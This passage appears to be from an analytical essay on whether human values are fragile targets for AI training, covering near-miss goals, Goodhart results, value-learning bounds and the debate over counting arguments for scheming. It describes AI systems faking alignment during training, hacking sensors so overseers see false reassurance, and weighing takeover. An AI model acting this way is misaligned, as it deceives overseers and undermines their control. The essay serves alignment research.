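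The essay compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. Repeated tests will reveal leaks and drag, but they won't show whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Shipbuilders can fill the gap with theory about waves and materials, but AI developers have little theory of this kind to rely on. Training a system not to show a bad behavior may also hide the cause instead of removing it.

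Correction works only on the value dimensions where errors are visible. If 90 of a hundred dimensions were fully correctable and each of the other ten independently had probability p = 0.1 of being acceptable, the acceptable share would be 10⁻¹⁰. According to the essay, an honest AI system could make some hidden errors visible by reporting them, but it would probably often have to guess, as its developers do, how it will behave in conditions it hasn't yet met.

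The essay concludes that this approach is "near guaranteed to fail". It bases that estimate on imagining flaws that could pass every test and judging how plausible they are, but acknowledges that this could overestimate the risk because it rewards creativity in finding far-fetched flaws. It also says that better tools for detecting and fixing problems would improve the odds somewhat. The argument is a good reason not to count every dimension as correctable, but it doesn't establish how many hidden dimensions there are.

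Another objection is that correction moves the system towards what its overseer wants, and the overseer may be wrong. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that people may give too much weight to a current ideology, or may have no interest in hearing arguments against their moral beliefs. Suppose the true target is 0.5 but the overseer believes it is 0.6, and each round of correction halves the system's distance to 0.6. A system that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.55, then to 0.575, so correction takes it out of the acceptable region.

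The process can end well only if the overseer's own values improve over time, which requires a second basin around the values people would be right to hold. The post notes that if this basin is broad, other approaches could rely on it too, including building an AI that learns human values directly. Corrigibility would then lose some of its claimed advantage. A commenter replies that corrigibility's advantage is that it avoids locking in wrong preferences. The post's author doubts this, because an overseer who won't reconsider a mistake could lock it in anyway.

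Another commenter guesses that a broad basin exists if people are careful enough, but is "very thin along some dimensions" and very thick along others. The thin dimensions would then mostly determine the share of goals that fall inside the basin, as a few tight tolerances do for a box. A third commenter asks whether correction would lead to only one outcome. If people shape the AI system while it shapes the society they grow up in, each step could look reasonable to people at the time, but the process could still settle in any of several stable states, some of which people today would reject.

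## Near-misses: how much value a slightly wrong goal loses

In a hundred dimensions, widening every tolerance by 10% multiplies the volume of a box by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. So for every goal inside the original limits, about 13,800 lie just outside them. A typical goal in the wider box exceeds the original limits in about nine dimensions, by less than a tenth of the tolerance each time.

If each of these near-misses keeps just 1% of the value of a goal inside the limits, together they hold about 138 times as much value as all the goals inside. Even if every near-miss counts in full, the acceptable share can stay tiny. With a p of 0.1, it rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 10⁻⁹⁶. The share becomes large only if the tolerances were already loose.

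A goal can also miss by being badly wrong in a few dimensions and right in the rest. With a p of 0.1, goals that fail in one to five of the hundred dimensions fill about 4.5 trillion times as much of the space as goals that fail in none. Much of the dispute about near-misses concerns whether an AI system would get many values slightly wrong or a few completely wrong.

### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

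Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* each remove one value completely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this is an odd meaning of "fragile". Even if setting one component to zero would ruin a set of values, a small error in every component might not. Small errors also seem more likely when an AI system learns values from a large amount of data.

Grace compares values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, so faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do, though Grace once saw one produce a face of green goo. She suspects the worry about missing values dates from a time when people expected to write human values down by hand.

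She also argues that human values can't be a single point. People would probably still disagree after careful reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's goal fell within that range, the result would be no worse on average than letting some other person decide the future. (Grace grants that this could still be a large loss by your own values.)

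In a footnote, she concedes that the tolerance could be zero in some dimensions, so any error there would be catastrophic. She claims only that the acceptable region is larger than a point. The concession is a large one in the box model, because a single tolerance of zero makes the acceptable share zero, however loose the other limits are.

Grace expects the error in a trained system's goal to be small, because more data reduces it and because people also seem to learn their values partly from examples. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal. Such a system wouldn't be a near-miss, because its real goal could be almost anything.

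### Are faces a fair comparison?

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept that human values can tolerate an error that is small in every situation. They expect instead that a goal would be nearly perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in some others. For example, an AI system might take over the sensors people use to check on it and make everything look fine when it isn't. A goal learned from human approval could rate this outcome highly. Jenner and Treutlein think the differences between people's values are much milder, because nearly everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them.

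They also argue that a face generator has an easier task. It only has to produce more images like the ones it learned from, whereas a system meant to outperform people has no examples of superhuman performance to copy. Such a system could instead search for whatever an evaluator scores highest, but when the evaluator is a network trained to recognise faces, that search finds an image that isn't a face.

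Forum commenters disagreed about whether this is the right test. One pointed out that setting a generator's random inputs to their most likely values produces an ordinary face. Another answered that someone trying to write a great essay wants the best one, not the most typical one. A third doubted that agents choose plans by how strongly the plans trigger their concepts, since people don't choose partners that way.

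Ronny Fernandez raised another problem with Grace's comparison. People recognise faces almost perfectly, but they are much worse at recognising good worlds. The training data could therefore include outcomes that look wonderful to people but are actually terrible, and a system that learned human judgment perfectly would also learn its mistakes.

In a recorded conversation with Fernandez, Ege Erdil added that the stakes are different. If a generator produces one bad face in a million, nobody is harmed and its developers can correct it. If a single decision could be disastrous, the same error rate could be unacceptable, even though the average error is low.

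### Small errors and large losses

The disagreement between Grace and her critics depends partly on how to measure the size of an error. Fernandez suggested imagining the whole future as chosen by your own value system and as chosen by another, then comparing the two by your own values. The difference is your regret, the value you lose when the other system chooses. Erdil expected the regret to be large even between the two of them, and Fernandez agreed.

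Regret must be small if the error is small everywhere. Let U be the true value of an option and U′ the AI system's score for it, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x is the best option and x′ is the one the system chooses, then

U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the system scores x′ at least as highly as x. The regret is therefore at most 2ε, regardless of the number of dimensions. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with two actions that reaches this limit. One action is worth 2β and the other is worth nothing, but the system scores both at β. Each score is off by β, and a system that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2β.

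A small average error guarantees much less. Suppose there are N options worth between 0 and 1. For the system to lose an amount r, its errors on the best option and the one it picks must add up to at least r. If it is exactly right about every other option, its average error can be as low as r/N. If the options are all the combinations of a hundred yes-or-no features, N is about 10³⁰, so the system can lose everything even with an average error of one in a trillion. Adding dimensions makes this worse because it multiplies the number of options.

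The railway example from Cross and colleagues is an error of this kind, because the AI system is wrong about only one state. They prove that if people give no state a perfect score of 1, any limit on the share of wrong states that allows even one wrong state can let through a catastrophic value function. A junction with 20 two-way switches has about a million states, so the limit would have to be below one in a million to rule this out.

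The result is more encouraging if people consider many states perfect. A value function then guarantees the worst outcome only if it gives the worst state a 1 and every perfect state less than 1. If 1% of the million settings were perfect, no function that was wrong on 1% or fewer could guarantee the worst outcome. Such a function could still cause a collision, because a perfect setting and the worst one might tie for the highest score.

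### How hard the system optimises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes the strength of the optimisation in his definition of value fragility. He imagines two agents whose values differ slightly after reflection. He calls value fragile if a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values would by default be quite low in value according to the other's.

Carlsmith gives several cases where this fails. Someone whose main concern is preventing suffering would have little objection to a universe full of paperclips. An AI system that cared a little about what other agents want might also give them a good future if its own wants were easy to satisfy.

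He thinks extreme optimisation matters because it breaks correlations. Two slightly different ideas of honesty and helpfulness lead to much the same behavior when an agent chooses from a restricted set of options, but they may lead to very different behavior when it searches far beyond that set. He worries that constantly imagining AI systems that want paperclips makes value look more fragile than it is, because paperclips are not a slightly wrong version of human values. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that people want. He considers it an open question how much optimisation it takes to turn a small difference into a large loss.

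A forum reviewer of an earlier essay by Grace describes value fragility as a measure of sensitivity, which depends on the kind of error and on how the system acts on its goal. Two people who agree about human values can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile if they imagine different systems.

Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to limit optimisation, for instance with a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top fraction q of its options. If the average error over all options is δ, the average error over that top fraction can't exceed δ/q. Suppose there are a million options, and the one ranked first is terrible. A maximiser always chooses it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses it once in 10,000 tries on average. But the quantilizer will also rarely choose the best option.

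*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about proxies. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe, and would do better acting with no information about the true goal, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about that goal. But under certain conditions, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a few bits are enough for some proxy to improve on present performance.

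*When is Goodhart catastrophic* found that strong optimisation can be safe if large errors are rare enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that as extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) defines the worst case as the expected true value falling to its minimum as the proxy rises to its maximum. Its definitions don't assume that errors are independent of the goal, so they can also describe systematic misunderstandings.

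### Leaving values out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy omits some values. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute also has a minimum. An AI system optimises a proxy that rewards some attributes and ignores at least one.

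Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute will be at its minimum. If one weren't, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute included in its objective, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this isn't necessarily bad, and their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach that level must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any such proxy will eventually push people to that level or below if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough. Without compactness, the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

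Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute increases. Trade-offs that were worthwhile at first then eventually become harmful.

The result also depends heavily on how low the ignored attributes can go. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. The designers reward only the first two attributes. If they reward them equally and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

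Ignoring half the attributes therefore loses 29% of the value. With a hundred attributes and the same rules, ignoring one would lose only 0.5%. In the theorem, the loss can be unlimited because an ignored attribute's minimum can be as low as necessary.

Cross and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Neth, who finds the result insightful. But Neth objects that the model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes, while a proxy could also respond to every attribute and still be simpler than human values. Grace makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which proxies that respond to every attribute can be catastrophic too.

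Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. If the system has to leave the ignored attributes unchanged, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. People can also keep updating the proxy to reward the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

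### A budget for a hundred goods

A small error in a goal and an omission from it can lose very different amounts of value, as a simple example shows. An AI system divides a fixed budget among a hundred goods that people value equally. The value of each good is the logarithm of the amount spent on it, so doubling the spending on any good always adds the same value. If the system maximises a weighted sum of these logarithms, it gives each good a share of the budget equal to that good's share of the total weight. With the right weights, each good gets 1%.

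Suppose each weight has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10%. The average loss per good is the logarithm of the average weight minus the average logarithm of the weights. For small errors, this is about half their variance, or 0.005, which is about the same loss as cutting the budget by 0.5%. The number of goods hardly affects this figure.

Larger errors lose more value, but they aren't ruinous. If the weights are typically off by a factor of two (a standard deviation of ln 2 in their logarithms), the loss is about 21% of the budget. If the weights divide a fixed total at random, with all divisions equally likely, the loss is about 44%. Spending on things that people don't care about wastes exactly the share of the budget it uses.

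The goal with 10% errors has a cosine of about 0.995 with the true one, but it would usually fail a limit of ±20% on every weight. Each error has a 95.45% chance of staying within that limit, which is two standard deviations, so all hundred do so only about 1% of the time. With a thousand goods, the loss is still about 0.5% of the budget, but the chance of passing drops to 6 × 10⁻²¹. This limit would therefore reject nearly all the goals this process produces, even though they lose very little value.

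Reducing the weight of a single good, with the other 99 correct, has the following cost:

| Weight of one good, compared with the right weight | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|
| One half | 0.2% |
| One tenth | 1.4% |
| One hundredth | 3.5% |
| One millionth | 12% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 49% |
| Zero | 100% |

A weight of zero is as bad as losing the entire budget, because the logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero. But a weight one millionth of the right size is only as bad as losing 12% of it. This supports Grace's distinction between small errors and missing values. It also illustrates a comment on her earlier essay, that there is no ready-made way to measure the distance between two sets of values, since 10⁻³⁰ and zero are almost identical numbers but give very different results when used as weights.

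The unlimited loss depends on using the logarithm. If value were the square root of spending, leaving out one good would do as much harm as cutting the budget by 1%, which is about the same as the harm from random 10% errors in every weight. The fraction of the best value achieved would then equal the cosine of the angle between the true and mistaken weights, as it does when the feasible outcomes form a ball. The choice between the logarithm and the square root depends on whether more of everything else can make up for the complete loss of one good. Yudkowsky's example of a future without consciousness suggests that it can't for some values.

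### A system with no interest in variety

So far, the system has had the right kind of goal with the wrong weights. Now suppose its goal is linear, so each extra unit of a good counts the same however much of that good there already is. The system will spend the whole budget on the good with the highest weight and nothing on the other 99. If its weights have random 10% errors, that good is the one whose weight has the largest upward error.

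The loss depends on how people value the goods. If their values are also linear and the goods are equally valuable, they lose nothing, because every way of dividing the budget is equally good. If the true weights also vary by 10%, the system chooses a good that is on average about 6% less valuable than the best one. But if value is the square root of spending, putting everything into one good achieves only a tenth of the value of an even split, the same loss as cutting an evenly split budget by 99%. If value is logarithmic, the loss has no limit.

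The weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the true ones. The system's error is that it has no diminishing returns, like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. Even with perfect weights, it would rate spending everything on one good as highly as an even split. Comparing the weights alone would not reveal this error.

With linear values, an omission can also lose much of the value even when small errors lose little. If one use of resources is ten times as valuable as the next best, as on some of the fussy views, 10% errors in the weights will almost never change which use the system chooses. But if the best use had a weight of zero, the system would choose the next best and lose 90% of the value.

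### What the system would lose

Carlsmith points out that value fragility can also affect whether an AI system tries to take control. If its values differ slightly from people's and value is fragile in both directions, the future people would create is nearly worthless to it. The system then has more reason to attempt a takeover, even if it might fail. If a takeover would be very easy, the system might attempt one just to gain the last 1% of value.

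In the budget example, people and the system can lose different amounts when the other controls the budget. Suppose value is logarithmic and the system gives one good a weight of zero but weights the other 99 correctly. If the system controls the budget, people's loss is unlimited. If people control it, the system loses only the 1% they spend on that good. A linear system with 10% errors would lose more, about 20%, because an even split gives it the average of its weights instead of the highest. So a system could have a goal that would be disastrous for people and still have little to gain from taking control.

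## From small volume to the chance of hitting the target

A small acceptable region is dangerous only if AI systems are unlikely to end up inside it. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MacAskill questions whether the region's small size makes this unlikely. He writes that most directions he could fire a gun in would miss the target, but that this is little evidence of how likely he is to hit it when he aims.

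The objection is correct that a small share of acceptable goals doesn't by itself make reaching one unlikely, as the example of reading a telephone number off a card showed. The remaining dispute is over how accurately training steers a system toward those goals.

### The same region, small or large

Squaring a single coordinate changed the acceptable share from 10% to 18% in an earlier example, and a change of scale can matter far more with many dimensions. Suppose the goal space is a ball of radius 1 in a hundred dimensions, with the target at its center, and a goal is acceptable if it lies within 0.1 of the target. Under the uniform measure, the acceptable share is 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and half of all goals are more than 0.993 away from the target. If we instead describe each goal by its direction and distance r from the target, and treat all distances between 0 and 1 as equally likely,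 the acceptable share is 10%, whatever the number of dimensions. The only change is that r, rather than r¹⁰⁰, is now uniformly distributed.

A process might resemble the second measure if something like the amount of training data determined its overall accuracy, and its errors were then scattered across the dimensions. But a scale that measures distance from the target already has the target's location built into it. The second measure makes the acceptable region 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the first does, which is equivalent to about 329 bits of information about where the region is. Anyone who thinks training follows such a measure has to explain where that information comes from.

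The uniform measure needs a justification too, and the usual one is symmetry. Belrose and Pope (*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, 2024) point out that a die lands on each side equally often only because people design dice to do so. They add that assigning equal probabilities gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If every orientation in space were equally likely, dice would come to rest at all angles. If we counted only "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event would have a probability of 50%.

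A roulette wheel's results are nearly uniform for another reason. Nobody can control the spin finely enough to favor a pocket, so any smooth spread of speeds gives each pocket almost the same chance. Training would be similar if its results varied over a range much wider than the acceptable region, and if the causes of that variation were unrelated to where the region lies. The second condition is doubtful, because developers choose training data with people's wishes in mind.

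A small acceptable volume can mean a small chance of hitting the target even if the process that picks goals isn't exactly uniform. If the process makes no part of the goal space more than B times as likely as the uniform measure does, its chance of landing in the acceptable region is at most B × pⁿ. With an acceptable share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that chance is at most 10⁻⁵⁰ even when B is 10⁵⁰. But a very large concentration over the whole space can come from a modest one in each dimension. With a hundred dimensions, a process that always lands in the acceptable tenth of each range is only ten times as concentrated as the uniform measure in each dimension, but 10¹⁰⁰ times as concentrated over the whole space.

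### Counting questions instead of tries

Finding an acceptable goal by drawing at random takes 1/pⁿ tries on average, but someone who could ask yes-or-no questions about the target would need far fewer. Each answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so narrowing the whole space to a share of pⁿ takes at least n × log₂(1/p) answers. With p = 0.1 and a hundred dimensions, that is about 332 answers, or 332 bits, roughly the storage needed for 42 characters of plain text.

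Bisection comes close to this minimum. Suppose the target in one dimension is at 0.3, which the searcher doesn't know, and the tolerance is 0.05.

1. Is the target above 0.5? No, so it lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. Is it above 0.25? Yes, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.5.
3. Is it above 0.375? No, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.375.
4. Is it above 0.3125? No, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.3125.

The searcher picks the middle of the remaining stretch, about 0.281, which can't be off by more than 0.032. Repeating this for every dimension gives the following costs:

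| Dimensions | Acceptable share | Minimum bits | Questions by bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 33 | 40 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 332 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,322 | 4,000 |

As the number of dimensions grows, the volume shrinks exponentially, but the number of questions grows only linearly. Halving the tolerance in a hundred dimensions divides the volume by about 10³⁰ and adds a hundred questions.

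Unreliable answers increase the number of questions needed without changing this pattern. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the minimum for a hundred dimensions rises from 332 questions to about 626. This calculation doesn't apply to answers that are consistently wrong, because asking again produces the same mistake.

The kind of feedback matters much more than a little noise. Suppose a searcher can only propose a complete goal and learn whether it is acceptable, as when dialling a telephone number. The first try yields about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁸ bits of information on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no, and finding an acceptable goal again takes around 10¹⁰⁰ tries. But if each of the hundred dimensions has ten possible settings and the searcher learns after each change how many are right, changing one setting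 at a time will find all the right settings in at most 900 changes.

This is why small volumes haven't prevented evolution or engineering from hitting their targets. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument about AI with a common creationist one, which counts the possible proteins or DNA sequences, notes that a vanishing fraction of them work, and concludes that a working one could never have arisen by chance. Natural selection keeps partial improvements, so it doesn't have to find a complete organism in one draw. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the same point with wings, which very few genomes produce but which evolved more than once. Very few ways of shaping metal make an aircraft either, but aircraft are common.

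The essay is the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*. Its arguments about how people might aim for a great future led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from less than 1% of what it could be to around 10%. He later settled on 5% to 10%. Forethought considers a mostly great future unlikely if nobody is trying to bring one about.

Aircraft designers could see whether a machine flew and build another if it crashed, an advantage that AI developers may lack. A system can also have enough information and still be unable to use it. One participant in a forum discussion of this problem compared it to a fast connection with someone who speaks another language. The connection can carry any number of bits, but the two people still need a translation. Training data surely contains more than 332 bits about human values, so the difficulty must lie in getting a system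 to adopt those values.

### The cost of learning a thousand values

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites a figure of 20 billion demonstrations for values with a thousand dimensions. The figure comes from a bound by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. The bound applies to a learner that watches an expert and tries to do about as well by the expert's standard, without knowing that standard.

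Behavior is judged by a reward that is a weighted sum of k features, each between 0 and 1, with unknown weights. A discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, so each feature's total over one demonstration is at most 1/(1 − γ). The learner estimates the expert's average total for each feature, then looks for a way of acting that produces the same averages. If all the averages match, the average rewards match too, whatever the weights are.

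The number of demonstrations depends on how accurate the estimates have to be. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, the average from m demonstrations is off by more than a fraction τ of its maximum with probability at most 2e^(−2mτ²). The chance that any of the k averages is off by that much is at most k times as large. Let ε be the permitted loss of reward, with half of it reserved for errors in these estimates. If the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, it is enough for each average to be accurate to within τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k). Setting the total chance of failure to δ then gives

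m = 2k × ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 21 billion demonstrations for a thousand features and 120 million for ten. This 100-fold increase in the number of features, k, multiplies the bound by about 177 because the bound grows as k × log k. Lowering γ to 0.9, which shortens the effective time horizon from about a hundred steps to ten, divides both figures by 100.

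*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* wrongly treats 20 billion as the number of demonstrations that learning needs. The bound guarantees that this many are enough, but far fewer might be. For instance, if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward for each step between −1 and 1, the factor √k drops out of the required accuracy. The same calculation then gives 21 million demonstrations for a thousand features instead of 20 billion, and this number grows only with the logarithm of k.

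To show that learning values is hard for every possible method, we need a lower bound. Nayebi (2026) proves several in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, have M objectives, each of which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents begin with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

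Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

This bound is linear in the number of objectives, like the 332 bits for a hundred dimensions. With a hundred objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 0.05, it comes to about 1,700 bits, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound becomes exponential only if the number of objectives or agents does, though Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. His example is a list with about as many objectives as the task has states, far longer than any list of human values philosophers have written down.

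The theorem describes a worst case, so other objectives and beliefs could require less communication. But Nayebi also makes agreement easier by assuming that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, send their messages without noise, and know what information the others started with. He argues that agreement could only be harder for real people and AI systems. Agreement in this sense requires an AI system only to predict the objectives' scores as people do, not to care about the objectives.

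Much of the communication the agents need comes from their different starting beliefs. A stronger bound replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of states and ν measures the distance between those beliefs. It applies only to methods in which the agents first establish shared beliefs in a particular way and no single bit shifts the probabilities too sharply. D can be extremely large, so Dν may matter more than the number of values. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, cites Scott Aaronson's result that when two agents begin with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on D.

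Nayebi also proves that the agents can always reach agreement with a number of messages at most proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). The M³ arises because each of the M objectives may use only 1/M of the permitted failure probability, and the number of messages each objective needs grows with the inverse square of its share. When the agents have limited computing power, the time his method needs becomes exponential in M. But this is an upper bound, like Abbeel and Ng's, so it doesn't prove that every method would be so slow.

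Nayebi's recommendation for oversight depends less on the number of values than on how rare the dangerous states are. A million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing a state that occurs once in a billion cases. He therefore proposes concentrating tests on situations where mistakes would be most serious, instead of covering all situations evenly.

### Where feedback doesn't reach

One critic of MacAskill keeps his metaphor but places the target beyond the Moon. The critic can confidently predict that MacAskill would miss it with a musket. The Moon takes up only about one 200,000th of all the directions from Earth, but almost anyone can point at it. The musket ball would miss because it can't travel that far, so better aim wouldn't help.

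The critic argues that training doesn't reach the target. Developers could try to write human values down formally, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years, or they could get an AI system to work out what people value and act on it. The second option requires a training objective that reliably produces this motive, and the critic thinks no laboratory has one. Imitating human behavior wouldn't be enough, because behavior comes from inconsistent drives.

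This is the geometric version of the earlier problem of errors that feedback doesn't correct. If feedback fixes k of n independent constraints and has no effect on the others, the chance that a goal meets all of them is p^(n−k). If feedback fixes 95 of 100 constraints and p is 0.1, it supplies 316 of the 332 bits, but the chance of an acceptable goal is still only one in 100,000. MacAskill's objection doesn't defeat this version of the argument, which holds even if training works perfectly wherever there is feedback.

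Another reply to MacAskill explains why some constraints might get no feedback, using an example similar to the cargo ship tested only on a lake. Testing a general while he is too weak to stage a coup doesn't show what he will do once he is strong enough, even if his army grows by only one soldier a day. MacAskill expects people to align somewhat weaker systems first and then use them to help align stronger ones. That would make feedback useful for stronger systems if the problems at each stage resembled those at the next.

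Yudkowsky now sees the difficulty here too. In a comment quoted in the same reply, he says the book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of value, because current methods are unlikely to get close enough for that kind of near-miss. Like Jenner and Treutlein, he expects parts of an AI system's goal to be roughly right in familiar situations and very wrong in others.

The result depends strongly on how often an unobserved constraint holds once training has fixed the observed ones. The table gives the chance that all the unobserved constraints hold, if they remain independent:

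| Chance that each one holds | 1 unobserved | 5 unobserved | 10 unobserved | 20 unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.001% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Generalization, meaning correct behavior in cases that training didn't cover, moves a system down the table. It can also make the unobserved constraints hold or fail together. For example, take the earlier model of a hundred one-sided scores with a correlation of 1/2, and suppose feedback covers 90 of them. A random goal that passes those 90 checks also passes the other ten with probability 91/101, or about 90%. If the scores were independent, that probability would be about 0.1%.

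The benefit depends on how the goal passed the first 90 checks. If developers repaired the 90 observed scores one by one and left the shared factor alone, the remaining ten would all pass only one time in eleven. Repairing each observed fault is therefore much less reassuring than finding a system that had few faults to begin with. If the scores have limits on both sides, as in the earlier example where each must fall in the middle half of its range, even a goal that passed the first 90 checks without repairs would pass the last ten at most 1.6% of the time.

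An experiment with a video game gives some evidence about real generalisation. Researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. This small amount of feedback was enough even though the system hadn't seen every possible position, but it did need some examples in which running right wasn't the same as finding the coin.

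### The dispute over counting arguments

Belrose and Pope criticize an argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. The argument is that a system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training unless it is a schemer, which will behave well in training with almost any goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

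Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of this argument. There are "more" networks that only memorise their training data than networks that learn a general rule, because a memorising network can do anything on new data, while a general one has to be right. By this reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that memorises, yet trained networks routinely handle new data well.

Their example is a network that adds four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every pair. The training set contained 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly. In the notation above, feedback fixes k = 992 of n = 100 million constraints, and p = 1/19,999. The formula p^(n−k) would put the chance of getting all the remaining sums right at one in 10^430,096,561. Even the share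 of functions that get half the new problems right was too small for their software to compute, but networks trained on this problem do generalise.

The parody seriously weakens any counting argument that assumes, without giving a reason, that unobserved constraints are independent. That assumption is far from true for addition, because a single rule determines every sum. Training also reached the tiny region around Pythia 31M, which a random draw would almost certainly miss.

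Several commenters replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Training searches over a network's parameters, and many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings favors a simple function like addition. Belrose and Pope respond to such simplicity arguments with another parody, a network that gives the same answer to every unseen problem. But that network would still have to store the 992 training answers separately, which could take about 14,000 bits, while a short program can add any two numbers. A count that gives more weight to simple functions can therefore predict generalisation, and the parody doesn't refute it.

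The implications of such a count for goals are less clear. One commenter argues that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. The list of possible goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and a specification that leaves the goal to chance is correspondingly shorter than one that requires helpfulness. Another commenter doubts that counting adds anything once we weight the possibilities. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

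A defender of the argument accepts that counting goals requires a measure, but claims that most goals differ from human values under every reasonable measure. Nobody in the discussion calculates this for a measure that resembles real training. The critic asks why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image recognition, or assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover. Another defense of the argument is that researchers spent years finding ways to prevent overfitting, so its absence today doesn't show that people were wrong to expect it. On that view, nobody has yet found the technique that prevents scheming.

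The most important reply is that an observation provides information about a system's goal only if different goals would have led to different behavior. A capable schemer gives the desired answers whether it wants blackness, paperclips or anything else, so every goal fits the training data equally well, and more examples supply no bits about which one it has. In the formula, k stays at zero for the system's goal, even if its behavior in training is perfect.

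Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a goal is separate from the machinery for pursuing it and unaffected by training. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behavior, so a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters. They add that a separate, interchangeable goal would be inefficient, because a network usually performs better when training adapts all its parts to one task. The philosopher Michael Huemer would assign equal probabilities only to variables that explain the others, so if behavior explains goals, we couldn't spread probability evenly over goals even under his rule.

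Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less without a specific cause. That seems too confident given their evidence. Networks that add numbers can't recognise that they are in training, so their success doesn't show how a system that could recognise this would behave. Belrose and Pope also describe poisoned image classifiers, like the one Scherlis and Belrose studied. Ordinary training didn't find such networks, even though they lay close to the ones it did find, but the poisoned networks' near-perfect training scores would not have distinguished them from ordinary ones.
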